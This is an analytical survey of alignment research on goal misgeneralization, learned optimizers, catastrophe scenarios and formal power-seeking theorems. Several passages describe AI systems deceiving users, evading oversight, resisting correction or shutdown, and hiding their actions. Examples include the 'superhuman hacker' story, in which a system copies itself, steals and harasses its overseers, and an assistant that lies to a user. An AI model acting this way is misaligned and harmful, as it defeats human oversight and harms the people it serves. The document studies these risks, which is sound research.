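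*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* repeats three estimates its author had made two years earlier: a 5–10% chance that scaling up pre-trained models would be a catastrophic problem by itself, a 10–15% chance that reinforcement learning would inadvertently select for misaligned personas with catastrophic results, and a 20–25% chance of catastrophe from large amounts of reinforcement learning on tasks that involve influencing the world over long periods. On this account, the risk depends mostly on whether the tasks are long enough to reward gathering resources and power. A system could learn to do that with or without an explicit objective inside it.

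Harm from deception or power-seeking is harder to produce without planning. Deceptive alignment requires a model to connect what it does now with what its trainers will do later, and Carlsmith's case for power-seeking also starts from systems that plan. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reports that Bengio and colleagues list long-term planning, deception and programming among the capabilities that could help misaligned models evade human control. The key follower, by contrast, would resist being switched off only if training had happened to give it a rule for doing so.

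### The lander that follows red ground

In the comments on *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?*, Wei Dai asked Barnett for a realistic case of malign generalization without a learned optimizer. Dai added that if Barnett had no example in mind and meant only that nobody should rule out the possibility, that was worth saying too. Barnett guessed at a 50% chance of later writing a post with detailed examples, and published the follow-up in January 2020.

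It describes a "switch-case" agent, named after a programming construct that picks an instruction according to which case applies. The agent observes the world, decides which of several states it is in, carries out the sequence of actions stored for that state, and repeats the process. It never compares plans or predicts their consequences.

Barnett's example is a simulated lunar lander that is rewarded for landing on a pad marked by two flags. Every pad in training is also red, so the agent can learn to use the colour and ignore the flags. When there is red ground to the left, it runs its left thruster at 45% and its right at 50%. It swaps the two settings when the red ground is to the right, and runs both thrusters at 35% when the red ground is directly below. If the real pads are blue and a nearby crater is red, the lander steers skilfully into the crater.

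More knowledge of the terrain wouldn't fix this, since the lander already locates red ground correctly. Barnett first called the outcome catastrophic, then acknowledged that a lander sitting safely in a crater might not be a catastrophe, and suggested instead imagining a vehicle that veers into the crater when it should have stopped to wait for instructions.

Evan Hubinger, a co-author of the 2019 paper, accepted that simple examples like this one can show capabilities generalizing without the objective. But Hubinger still thought that a system needs optimization to have capabilities robust enough to pose a serious risk, while remaining "pretty uncertain about that". The lander does little to change this view, because it is competent only while its three rules suit the conditions. If a thruster failed or a boulder stood in the way, it could not work out what to do, and people trying to stop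 it could rely on that.

### Rules on the outside, search on the inside

Barnett anticipated the objection that only simple agents work this way. He argued that the outer loop could stay the same while the actions it calls become far more sophisticated. One subroutine might prove theorems, and another might compute the fastest route to Paris. Some could run powerful searches, so agents built around search would have no competitive advantage. The agent as a whole would still follow rules about which subroutine to use, and it could still go wrong by applying the wrong rule.

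A commenter asked whether this conceded the argument, since computing the fastest route to Paris involves search. The commenter imagined an agent that cries when it is in pain, grins when it sees an attractive mate, and otherwise searches for the action that will give it the most grandchildren, and argued that adding the first two rules makes no meaningful difference to whether the agent is an optimizer. Barnett answered that the misalignment was in the outer loop, not in the search.

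Hubinger described the same agent as an optimizer with a piecewise objective, meaning one that changes from case to case. Researchers should be able to find and read a fixed list of cases fairly easily. Hubinger was more concerned about an objective that changes in a feedback loop with the system's own optimization, as human goals seem to, because it would be much harder to untangle. Even then, the system's robust capabilities would come from search.

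Barnett thought the piecewise description explained nothing. Suppose someone is told to become a doctor if a coin lands heads and a lawyer if it lands tails. It is better to describe this person as following the instruction than as maximizing an objective function that an observer invented. The observer could just as easily describe a calculator as maximizing the probability of producing whatever its program produces. If researchers expect to find an objective in a system that has only rules, their tools for inspecting it may fail.

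The example became threatening only when it included search, which supports Hubinger's view of where robust capabilities come from. But a route-finder can work perfectly and still do damage if a faulty rule decides when to use it and what destination to give it. Someone who inspected only the route-finder would find nothing wrong. Barnett's point therefore matters a lot for how to look for misalignment, but less for how dangerous a system without search could be.

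Part of the dispute is also about which systems count as learned optimizers. In the worked example, the cases without a misaligned learned optimizer had a probability of 0.40 and a 2% chance of catastrophe. Suppose that hybrids like Barnett's account for 0.02 of that 0.40, and that each has a 30% chance of catastrophe. Counting them as learned optimizers raises the probability of a misaligned learned optimizer from 0.10 to 0.12 and lowers the chance of catastrophe in the remaining cases from 2% to about 0.5%. A broad definition of "optimizer" thus makes the search premise more plausible and the remaining cases less severe, but the overall chance of catastrophe stays at 3.8% because the systems themselves haven't changed.

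It remains an open question whether a system could be very capable without any search. Shah generally agreed with Barnett that powerful agents could run on heuristics, though others with different intuitions found the argument unconvincing. The commenter who raised the Paris example thought a big enough look-up table could be that capable in principle, but doubted that such a system could compete with agents that search at least as much as humans do. After all, evolution could have relied on heuristics alone, but it produced animals that search. This is a good reason to expect some search in very capable systems, but not a strong reason to expect a single explicit objective, since humans seem to manage without one.

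### Competent failure without a plan

A system that shows no sign of planning can still do worse than fail. Shah and colleagues demonstrated this with an agent that other researchers had trained in a simulated 3D world. The agent earns reward for visiting coloured spheres in the correct order and loses reward for visiting one out of order. It doesn't know the order at the start. In training it was often accompanied by an expert bot that visited the spheres correctly, and it learned to follow the bot and remember the order after the bot left.

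Shah and colleagues then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in the worst possible order. The agent followed it anyway, steering around obstacles with its usual skill and losing more and more reward. It did far worse than if it had stood still or moved at random, which would usually have earned 0 or 1. The agent received its past rewards as an input, so it had evidence that something was wrong.

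For comparison, the researchers turned the agent's view upside down. It got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. This is also a failure to generalize, but a much less harmful one. Keeping its ability to navigate and follow made the agent do worse by the measure its designers cared about, as Barnett's definition of malign generalization requires.

However, the severity of the harm depended on the partner. The experimenters had built the anti-expert to be as harmful as possible in that environment, and the agent only imitated it. Similarly, a program that copies a skilled investor would lose money if the investor's judgement went bad, but it wouldn't discover new ways of losing money. The experiment shows that competence aimed at the wrong goal can be worse than incompetence, but it doesn't show that an imitator can be as harmful as a planner, which could look for harmful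 options that nobody had demonstrated.

Shah and colleagues' examples of catastrophe do involve planning. They compare two very knowledgeable and intelligent systems, one that does its task as intended and one that is deceptively aligned. Both behave identically in training, even if the feedback is perfect, so training scores alone can't distinguish them. The deceptively aligned system, however, would be planning to get around human oversight.

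In their "superhuman hacker" story, a company trains a system to write changes to software, using programmers' judgements of which changes are best. The company wants code that does what the programmers asked for, but the system's goal is to get people to click the "merge" button that accepts its changes. At first, the best way to get clicks is to write good code. Then the system learns from the internet that it is a neural network supervised by researchers who will stop it if it does anything catastrophic. It waits until it can act unnoticed, hacks into other computers to run copies of itself, steals billions of dollars, and bribes people to click. It empties the bank accounts of anyone who tries to interfere and harasses them online.

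Shah and colleagues consider the story quite implausible as written, though they know of no concrete technical reason to rule out such a catastrophe. The story depends on much more than their definition of goal misgeneralization requires, including planning. The system in the story understands its own situation, predicts how people will respond, chooses between strategies, and waits for the right time to act.

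The definition of goal misgeneralization can consistently cover the hacker story without requiring that every system be able to plan or have reason to deceive. A system could also plan without scoring alternatives against an explicit objective. But because the hacker has features the definition doesn't require, the severity of its story isn't evidence about the severity of goal misgeneralization in general. An argument that takes its probability from simple agents that follow the wrong cue and its severity from the hacker still needs an estimate of how often misgeneralizing systems will also be able to plan and have reason to deceive.

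Shah and colleagues also describe a milder, more ordinary case. Before the COVID-19 pandemic, an assistant learns to book restaurants for Alice and her friends. When the pandemic starts, Alice asks for a video call. The assistant tries to persuade her to go to a restaurant instead and falsely tells her that vaccinated people can't catch the virus. A learned habit of steering people toward restaurants might produce this conversation without any long-term scheme. The harm to Alice could be serious, but she can stop using the assistant, and the assistant isn't trying to prevent that. Shah and colleagues expect the worst failures when a model actively tricks people into thinking it is doing what they want.

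### Catastrophe without a single coherent agent

All these cases involve one system at a time. A commenter on Barnett's lander mentioned ants, which sometimes follow one another in an endless circle called a death spiral. Each ant may be following simple rules with no search, but the colony as a whole does search for food, and the spiral is a failure of that search. A society that runs on many AI systems might fail in a similar way, even if no system has a plan to cause harm.

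Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* describes two ways this might happen. In the first, harm arises because machine learning is better at goals people can measure quickly. It is easier to train a system to persuade someone than to help them find out what is true, and easier to reduce reported crime than to prevent crime. As AI systems take over more of the work of companies and governments, the measured goals diverge further from the real ones. Police forces hide failures and suppress complaints, and companies profit by manipulating customers and capturing regulators. People correct the measures for a while, but eventually the arrangement becomes too complicated for them to understand, and they have to rely on AI systems to correct it too.

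There may be no clear moment when everyone sees that something has gone wrong, because people really do get richer for a time. A country that slows down to fix the problem falls behind economically and militarily. Human reasoning gradually loses its influence over where society is heading.

This story involves a lot of optimization, but it doesn't need a system with a secret goal. Christiano describes machines searching huge spaces of possible actions, and "millions of optimizers pursuing simple goals". None of them has to be coherent across the whole world, or to have learned a goal other than the one that training rewarded. The problem is the reward itself, so the scenario isn't covered by the wrong-goal premise, which requires a goal that differs from the base objective. Someone who relies on this scenario is making a broader case about misalignment, and can't count its severity toward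 the premise that models learn the wrong goal.

Christiano's second scenario does involve learned goals. Training searches through an enormous number of ways of thinking, and some may produce systems that seek influence. Once these systems understand the world well enough, they will score well in training, because scoring well is a good way to gain influence. They stay useful and look harmless until some shock, such as a war or a major cyberattack, leaves people unable to recover from many automated systems failing at once. Then their incentives change, and they compete for control of what comes afterward. The influence-seeking may be spread across an economy of interacting systems, but it is intelligent and responds to incentives, so this scenario depends on something much like planning.

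A failure that starts gradually may still end in force. Carl Shulman commented that the essay's wording misled readers into thinking that no robot armies would be involved. He reads both scenarios as ending with AI systems controlling or creating military power that humanity can't overcome.

#### Selection for deception

A commenter defending Christiano's measured-goals scenario against the DeepMind team faced the objection that deception without a larger aim stays limited. The commenter replied that markets supply the direction that individual systems lack, and that widespread use extends their reach. Companies can come to look ruthless without anyone intending it, because the gentler ones go out of business. The objector accepted that a flawed reward could be the only technical cause of an existential catastrophe if social conditions were bad enough.

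That is a real concession, but selection is a slower route to severe harm than planning. It takes many rounds and can favour only the kinds of deception that bring an advantage. Customers, courts and regulators also influence which systems are selected, and they can penalise deception when they discover it. A planner might find a way around them at the first attempt, whereas a population of systems has to find one by chance, and it then has to spread. Selection is therefore dangerous mainly if people can't see what is happening or can't respond quickly enough.

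Another participant in the debate thought that power-seeking was still necessary to make this kind of problem permanent. If an AI system becomes as indispensable as fossil fuels, people may be unable to remove it, but they might still be able to improve it. For example, YouTube's recommendation algorithm originally maximized clicks, and the company later changed it to learn from human feedback. Short-term incentives, regulatory capture and honest disagreement about whether things are going badly slow down such corrections. But it isn't obvious why these obstacles would get much worse over hundreds of years unless the AI systems resisted correction. Someone who took the measured-goals scenario seriously agreed that misaligned power-seeking is the main way the problem would become permanent.

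In an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety research, Christiano described a point at which people can no longer undo the changes they have made. By then, he said, almost all of the "people" doing anything in the world are AI systems that don't want the changes undone. Opposition from AI systems is central to this account too, so the disagreement is narrower than it first appears. Flawed measures and economic selection can give AI systems great influence without any of them planning to get it, but the most widely accepted explanation of why people couldn't take that influence back is that the systems would resist.

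#### Failures that spread

Cascading failures require less of each system. Shah and colleagues point out that many features of the world never change during training, such as the absence of a major world war and the low price of clean water in developed countries. If one of these changes, a few systems may fail, and their failures change the world further, which exposes more systems to unfamiliar conditions. Christiano describes a similar chain reaction, made worse by frightened people whose usual incentives have broken down.

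The connections between systems matter more here than how clever each one is, as a simple calculation shows. If each failure causes 0.5 further failures on average, one initial failure leads to an average of 2 failures in total, including the first. If each causes 0.9, the average total is 10. At 1 or more, failures can keep spreading until people intervene or few vulnerable systems are left.

This also weakens the lesson of the prison example, whose figure of one in 100,000 assumes that the five security layers fail independently. If all five depend on the same AI model, and there is a 1% chance that some unusual condition disables it, the chance that they all fail together is at least 1%, a thousand times higher. A shared weakness can make separate defences fail at the same moment, as Bob's planning does, but without requiring any intelligence. But nobody is waiting to exploit such a failure,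 so people have a chance to repair the damage unless a disaster follows directly.

#### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues (2025) make the argument that relies least on a single agent. According to the summary in Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), they describe AI replacing human labour and human decisions in the economy, large amounts of AI-generated content changing the culture, and governments coming to depend on AI administration that leaves little room for democratic participation. These changes reinforce each other. A state that doesn't need its citizens' labour has less reason to represent them, and people who are losing political influence may find it harder to organize. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions wouldn't be enough.

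*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that people can lose control without any AI gaining it, if AI disrupts their institutions badly enough. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a policy document, also includes gradual, systemic change among the ways loss of control could happen.

One critic replied that if each AI system did what its user wanted, the problem wouldn't threaten humanity's existence. People could ask their AI systems where a particular form of government was likely to lead, and if the answer was total human disempowerment, they could choose another. A defender of the scenario answered that companies, states and other organizations, rather than individuals, mostly build and deploy AI, and that they serve human interests less well than they appear to. AI systems loyal to these organizations could keep them in power at people's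 expense.

The answer depends mainly on whether people would notice in time and still have enough power to act. Jedlička doubts that they would stay passive. In the gradual scenarios, feedback always makes matters worse, and society slides toward catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Jedlička instead expects people to protest, organize and fight over AI, and different countries to take different paths. Jedlička thinks this makes a smooth decline unlikely but doesn't make the future safe, since the conflict could itself be very destructive. The criticism gives more reason to doubt that the scenario is likely than to doubt that it would be severe.

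These routes show that severe harm doesn't logically require a learned optimizer with the wrong objective, but they support the wrong-goal premise much less strongly. Flawed measures can cause trouble even when models learn exactly the goal they were trained on, and gradual disempowerment could happen with well-behaved models. Cascades may include models that pursue wrong goals, but also models that break.

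### What makes a failure severe

Arguments about search tend to conflate four factors that affect how much harm a failure does, and the cases differ on all four: competence in new conditions, consistency of direction, scope of deployment, and whether people can reverse the damage.

| Case | Competence | Consistency | Scope | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-seeking lander | Low outside its rules | High | One vehicle | Easy to retrain |
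| Follower of the anti-expert | Good at moving and following | High | One simulation | Easy to retrain |
| Superhuman hacker | Very high | High | Computers and finance worldwide | The system resists correction |
| Spreading failures | Can be low | Low, but failures coincide | Many connected systems | Depends on whether people can cope without them |
| Flawed measures | High at the measured task | High for each measure | Much of the economy | Depends on resistance and dependence |
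| Gradual disempowerment | High | No shared goal needed | Whole society | Harder as people lose power |

Search most clearly affects competence, because it lets a system respond to obstacles that were absent from its training, such as people's attempts to stop it. Whether search makes a system more consistent is less clear. The lander heads for red ground every time without searching, and a system that searches could still pursue different objectives in different situations.

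Consistency matters most when errors would otherwise cancel out. Suppose an AI system makes a million payments, each wrong by $100. If each payment is equally likely to be too high or too low, independently of the others, the total will typically be off by about $100,000. If the errors all go in the same direction, it will be off by $100 million. But some errors, such as a car swerving right one day and left the next, don't cancel out, so an inconsistent system can still do serious harm if enough people depend on it.

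People largely decide how much a system without search controls. A key follower in a game and a simple controller in a power grid might have equally crude rules, but a failure in the grid could cut off hospitals. The chance of catastrophe from such systems therefore rises as companies and governments give them more to control. A planner, by contrast, may be able to widen its own reach, as the hacker does by copying itself onto other computers.

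The same behaviour can do more severe harm when its effects can't be reversed. In another of Shah and colleagues' experiments, an agent earned reward by chopping down trees, which grew back more slowly when few were left. As it became good at chopping, it usually cleared the whole forest. When the trees could still grow back slowly from nothing, the agent got almost no reward for a long time and eventually learned to chop sustainably. When the researchers set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, the agent still cleared the forest, and the trees could not grow back.

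*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) builds the same consideration into its definition of loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. By that standard, an accident with a high death toll might not count, while a quiet change might. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) expresses the point as a sum:

P(E) = p × (1 − Q) + P(E without C)

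Here E is an existential outcome, such as extinction or permanent disempowerment, C is an acute catastrophe, p is the probability of C, and Q is the chance of avoiding E if C happens. If p is 4% and Q is 75%, the first term is 1%. If there is also a 1% chance of E without C, the total probability of E is 2%. The main risk from a misaligned planner is that it lowers Q, because it can work against the recovery. Systems that don't plan can still raise p, and they can also lower Q by making people dependent on them.

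## Can one idea of a goal be both likely to apply and useful for prediction?

A planner that worked against its overseers would do the most harm in situations nobody had tested, such as its first real chance to escape their control. Knowing that a system has a goal helps predict what it would do in those situations only if the goal is of a kind that carries over from situations people have observed.

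In 2023, Rohin Shah proposed two tests for any definition of an AI system's "objective". A definition is *probable* if there is a good argument that the systems people build will have an objective in that sense. It is *predictive* if someone who knows that a system has such an objective, and has seen its behaviour on a limited set of training data, can predict important parts of its behaviour in new situations, such as whether it will turn on people once it could succeed. Shah argued that people can choose a definition that passes either test, but no known definition passes both for large neural networks. A definition that passed both would let people predict how future systems will generalize, and nobody yet understands deep learning well enough to do that.

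This problem is close to the trade-off between plausibility and severity. If a definition of a goal is likely to apply to a system, the premise "the system has a wrong goal" is easy to accept, but the step from that premise to catastrophe requires a definition that helps predict what the system will do. Predictiveness isn't the same as severity, though, because a predictive definition could also support a confident forecast that a system is harmless.

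*Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* illustrates the problem with two programs that play tic-tac-toe. One reads the rules and searches for the best move, and the other looks up its move in a giant table. They play identically under the original rules, so nobody could tell them apart by watching those games. If the rules change so that three in a row loses, the first program adapts, but the second keeps making rows of three.

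This difficulty concerns situations as unfamiliar as those an AI would encounter while deliberately carrying out a plan that ends in catastrophe. Not every unfamiliar input poses it. For example, Shah was happy to predict that GPT-3, an early large language model, would continue an English sentence it had never seen with more English.

### Six definitions of an objective

Some definitions of an objective locate it in a part of the system or its training, and others infer it from behaviour. Shah compared six definitions, and the last column of the table applies each to the agent that follows keys in Barnett's maze game.

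| What counts as the objective | Probable? | Predictive? | For the key follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reward function used in training | Yes | No | "Open chests", which wrongly predicts the test mazes |
| The measure that an internal search circuit uses to score outcomes | No | Yes | None, because it has no such circuit |
| Whatever the network loosely optimizes toward | Yes | No | Something involving keys |
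| Any function that its behaviour maximizes everywhere | Yes | No | "Do whatever this network does" |
| A simple function that its behaviour maximizes everywhere | No | Yes | None, because its rule misses some keys |
| Any function that its training behaviour maximizes | Yes | No | Both "collect keys" and "open chests" |

A system trained by reinforcement learning has a reward function by construction, but current systems don't usually keep pursuing that reward in new situations. Most just fail, and a few competently pursue something else. Shah considered it an open question whether future systems would be different.

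A search circuit that scores outcomes would be much more informative, because anyone who knew the measure could work out which action scores highest in any situation. But other designs could perform the same tasks. Even if training favours simple solutions, such a circuit may not be the simplest. Shah's counterexample is an agent that knows a lot about the world and then learns to solve mazes without loops. Several simple procedures would succeed, including planning a route to the exit and keeping one hand on the wall. Loosening the definition to "something like optimization toward some goal" makes it plausible again that the agent fits it, but the definition can then no longer be used to predict what the agent will do outside the maze.

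The behavioural definitions have the same problem. If any function is allowed, even a bottle cap maximizes one, but nobody can write that function down without already knowing the bottle cap's behaviour, so it can't be used to predict that behaviour. Requiring a simple function, such as the number of paperclips in the world, makes prediction possible again, but Shah saw no strong argument that deep learning produces systems that maximize one. The last definition covers only behaviour in training, much as the definition of goal misgeneralization covers behaviour in one setting at a time. It makes sense to say that AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game program, aims to win at Go, even though it doesn't play perfectly. But many functions fit any limited record of behaviour, and they give different predictions outside it.

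The four probable definitions are probable because they add almost nothing to what people already know from the training set-up or the observed behaviour, and for the same reason they don't help with prediction. Shah therefore preferred to drop the word "objective" and spell out the inference in the form "the system has tended to do X in training, and in situation Y it will do Z, for reason R".

### Reasons for expecting dangerous behaviour

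Several familiar arguments offer such a reason, and Shah found each plausible but was not confident in any of them. One is that a system powerful enough to design molecular machines must be good at working out which actions lead to which results, so it will also identify gaining resources and manipulating people as useful. A stronger version is that all powerful thinking relies on a few simple patterns, such as acquiring things that make it possible to do more later, and that it would be very hard to build a powerful system without them. Another argument is that general-purpose search is so useful that advanced systems will contain it. Shah regarded general-purpose search as one of many possible designs.

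According to the argument from strong selection, if gradient descent is good enough at finding networks with low loss, it should find one whose goal is low loss itself, since that network would score better than one whose goal is what people want. Shah would find this fairly convincing at the limit of what gradient descent could achieve. But the first superhuman systems will be nowhere near the lowest possible loss, and they may reach their level of performance through some other kind of internal reasoning.

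Reassuring arguments fail in the same way. Clear concepts should help a system generalize, but a system with a clear concept of manipulation could use it either to protect people from propaganda or to persuade them to give it more autonomy. Training on short tasks might not produce systems that care only about short tasks. People choose those tasks for the sake of long-term results, as a chief executive's daily work serves the company's success, and a system might come to care about those results directly. So Shah's doubts are not a reason to expect safety. He thought the arguments for misalignment were strong enough to justify work on alignment, but not to justify confidence in disaster.

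### The comparison with people

One critic objected that the same reasoning would rule out talking about human goals. People predict each other well by considering what others want, and they did so long before anyone knew about neurons. Humans and advanced AI systems are both large neural networks that learn many tasks in many environments, so the critic thought this method should also work for AI.

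Shah answered that taking human goals too literally does lead to bad predictions, such as that anyone with an objective will seek power and try to wipe out everyone else. When people say that Alice is trying to advance her career, they assume that she also cares about other things. They also have long experience of other people and can consult their own minds, but they have neither advantage with a new kind of AI.

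The critic then argued that it would surely make sense to theorize about the goals of aliens who landed yesterday, or of octopuses that a cult had bred for intelligence for a century. Shah would still rather talk about how their behaviour generalizes. If they had done X so far, it might be reasonable to predict that they would keep doing X, and that looks a lot like saying that they have the goal of X. But Shah would be much less certain of it than the critic.

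The critic tried to show that the analogy supports the usual story about misalignment by imagining a random modern American uploaded to a computer. A billion copies would run at 1,000 times normal speed and work throughout the economy while automatic training made them ever more capable. The critic's gut estimate was a 90% chance that the copies would seize power and a 15% chance of existential catastrophe. For an artificial neural network in the same position, the estimates were 98% and 95%. Shah agreed that an enslaved person would probably take the chance to escape, but pointed out that the training might make the copies enjoy their work. Even if they did rebel, their reasons would be quite different from those in the usual story.

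The exchange suggests that a notion of goals can be both likely to apply and useful for prediction if people have enough experience with the systems it describes. Shah expects people to gain a lot of experience with future AI. However, they will have the least experience with systems that have a real opportunity to take over, where it matters most, because no one can safely observe many such systems.

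### What optimal agents do under most goals

Another way around the dilemma is to look for behaviour that most goals would produce. Researchers could then predict some of a system's behaviour without knowing which goal it had learned.

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith, Shah and colleagues, 2019) proved results of this kind for agents that act optimally. The agent moves between a finite number of states, each with a reward, and always follows the policy that earns the most reward over time. The paper defines the power of a state, roughly, as the average future reward an optimal agent could obtain from there, across many possible reward functions. Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. An agent that has shut down stays in one state forever, and the power of that state is 1/2, the average of one draw. If the agent can instead choose which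 of two states to stay in, the power of its current state is 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws.

The theorems compare actions by counting how many versions of a reward function favour each one. The versions come from shuffling which state gets which reward, in every possible way. If the futures available after one action include a copy of those available after another, then for any reward function, at least as many versions favour the first action as favour the second.

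A version of Pac-Man shows how the counting works. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can end up with a cherry or an apple. Suppose an agent values one of these three endings at 10, another at 5 and the last at 0. Death gets the 10 in only two of the six possible assignments, so staying alive is best in the other four. In the full game there are thousands of ways to carry on and only one immediate death, so the imbalance is much larger. Turner and colleagues conclude that, for agents that maximize their average reward over the long run, most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown, because a system that has shut down can't reach any other state.

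These results are exact, but they apply to an idealized agent. The environment must be finite and fully visible to the agent, its possible futures must have the required symmetry, and the agent must act optimally. Even superhuman systems rarely act optimally in complicated environments. "Most" also counts every shuffled reward function equally, whereas designers try to choose good ones. And the theorems don't show that agents will take power from people. Turner and colleagues only conjecture this, and say that no one yet formally understands when seeking power in their sense disempowers others.

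### Dropping optimality

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces optimality with a much weaker condition. Its decision-maker can be any procedure with an adjustable setting, such as a reward function or a number. The procedure is retargetable from A to B if there are n fixed ways of shuffling the setting that each turn any setting favouring A into one favouring B, and no two of these shuffles ever give the same result. If so, at least n times as many settings favour B as favour A.

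In the Pac-Man example, an agent that picks the most valuable ending is retargetable from death to survival, because swapping the value of death with that of either fruit changes its choice. A procedure with six numbered settings that chooses death only on setting 1 is also retargetable in this way, but a procedure that always chooses death is not.

The wider condition is weak enough to cover an agent that picks among the three endings at random, and that agent dies a third of the time whatever its setting. The theorem predicts which way most settings lean, but not that a system will persist when it meets obstacles or even do the same thing twice.

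The forecast can even reverse, depending on whether the system chooses between actions or outcomes. In the adventure game Montezuma's Revenge, the player can go up, down, left or right, or jump. Suppose that only going down avoids death. A procedure that takes the action with the highest assigned reward will choose one of the other four under most assignments of reward, and the player will die. If the procedure instead chooses between long-term outcomes, the player will usually survive, because many more outcomes are available to a living player. Predicting survival therefore requires knowing that the system selects outcomes, which is much of what the argument was supposed to avoid assuming.

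How easily changing the reward can redirect an agent also depends on how competent its learning algorithm is. The algorithm DQN never learns to leave the game's first room, so no change to the reward can make it leave. A better algorithm might be able to explore three more rooms and find a sword there. If it stays in the first room because the key there is worth more than the sword, swapping the two values will make it leave. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better algorithms are generally easier to retarget, and that sufficiently advanced training would therefore tend to produce agents that seek power in the real world. In their view, in 2022, the agents of that time were safe in this respect only because they couldn't learn such complicated behaviour.

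### Adding training

Neither paper deals with the fact that training shapes an agent's goal. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, address Shah's two tests directly. They define the training-compatible goals as all the reward functions for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. In the game CoinRun, for example, the coin is always at the end of the level during training, so "get the coin" and "reach the end" are both compatible.

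The trained agent then faces a new situation in which it can shut down or carry on. Suppose it can reach n states that it could keep revisiting. Shutting down earns a reward once, while a revisited state earns its reward on every visit. If each step's delay reduces the value of a reward by 10%, a state that the agent can enter immediately and never leave is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 times its reward. So if an agent prefers to shut down, shutdown must have a higher reward than any of the n states. Swapping shutdown's reward with that of any one of them gives a goal under which the agent carries on. Each goal that favours shutdown therefore has n counterparts that don't, so at least n/(n + 1) of the goals favour avoiding shutdown. That is at least 80% with four such states and at least 99% with 99.

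The proof assumes that the agent learns a goal drawn at random from the compatible set. It also assumes that the environment is finite, that the agent cares enough about the future, and that rewards are never negative. (If every step gave a negative reward, the agent might do best to stop.) The agent must also be unable to return from the new situation to any state it visited in training.

The theorem relies heavily on this last assumption, which allows the rewards in the new situation to be shuffled freely because none of them affects how the agent behaved in training. Although the goal is compatible with training, training does not constrain the choice that the theorem is about. Krakovna and Kramar hope that later work will relax these assumptions and investigate how likely they are to hold.

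Alex Turner, the lead author of the two earlier papers, thought they didn't hold. His counterexample was a network that learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always near the top-right corner. In new mazes, the network tended to head for that corner and look for cheese there. The set of training-compatible goals also includes rewarding only the bottom-left square of every new maze, and countless others just as strange, so a random draw from it would almost never produce what the network did. Turner had predicted the behaviour from a looser idea, that networks come to pursue obvious correlates of whatever earned reward in the past.

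Krakovna replied that the theorem isn't meant to predict everything an agent does. An agent's tendency to seek power may be predictable even if its behaviour in general isn't, and an agent that pursues correlates of past reward would probably find power useful too. Another defender pointed out that behaviour can be optimal for some reward function even if nothing in the network represents that function. Turner accepted this, but thought such a function was easy to find after the fact and much harder to use to predict behaviour beforehand. In Shah's terms, Turner agreed that the result was predictive given its assumptions, but denied that the assumptions were probable. He also regretted the thousands of hours he had put into the earlier theorems, because he thought treating reward functions as goals had made people worse at reasoning about real trained systems.

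### When power predicts choices

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) asks how much we can predict about an agent whose goals are completely unknown. The agent faces a sequence of choices that lead to a finite set of outcomes. It maximizes expected utility, which is the average value of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Its values are random, and each outcome is equally likely to be the one it prefers.

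More power, for Tarsney, means being able to bring about a wider range of probabilities over outcomes. There are four ways to make this exact:

- If one position offers everything another does and something more, the random agent is more likely than not to choose it.
- If a position expands what the agent can do in every direction, as extra money might, the agent is practically certain to choose it.
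- If a position offers more only after someone relabels the outcomes, the agent is at least as likely to choose it as the alternative.
- If it offers more in every direction after relabelling, the agent is again more likely than not to choose it.

The more certain forecasts require comparisons that are rarely possible in real choices, since most choices open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power could always predict what the random agent is likely to prefer. Suppose there are ten outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other nine equally likely. The other option lets it make any one outcome three times as likely as each of the rest. An agent that hates one outcome and is content with the other nine gets an expected utility of 1 from the first option and about 0.92 from the second. An agent that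 wants only one outcome gets about 0.11 from the first and 0.25 from the second. The two agents prefer different options, so no ranking of the options by power would predict both choices.

An agent's behavior is easier to predict when it has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Almost any goal would make such power attractive, unless the agent already expects to do very well without it or the downsides of trying are too great. The same reasoning predicts little in a world of many competing powers, where seeking power is risky and means giving up other good things. The prediction is therefore strongest for the kind of system that the worst scenarios describe. How likely an agent is to gamble on power when its chances are poor is still an open question, and Tarsney considers it the most interesting thing to calculate.

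Power in this sense need not come at anyone's expense. If friends are ordering a pizza together and would all go along with whatever anyone suggests, each of them has absolute power over the toppings. Conflict arises when agents want different things and won't defer to each other.

### Are most goals a guide to real ones?

Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that even a sound theorem about power would be far from showing that AI will cause a catastrophe. Power could help with many goals without agents pursuing it, and agents could pursue it without going so far as to permanently disempower humanity. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. A tendency to avoid shutdown would explain why a system already trying to disempower people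 would be hard to stop, but not why it would try.

Thorstad also questions the use of counting states, with an example that replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can move around in but never leave. If there are four states outside Dreamland and 96 inside, the highest reward will fall inside it in 96% of shuffles, so most agents should go in and stay. If that forecast is right, designers have an easy way to make agents harmless. If it is wrong because a sensible agent would see the dream states as much the same, then counting states was also a poor way to predict how agents respond to shutdown.

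This is a serious problem for any result that depends on shuffling rewards between states. It doesn't affect Tarsney's simplest comparison, which doesn't involve counting. An agent that stays on can usually get whatever it would have got by shutting down, by doing nothing, so staying on can only add to its options. But that supports only a mild preference for survival, and an agent might still give up survival for something it valued more.

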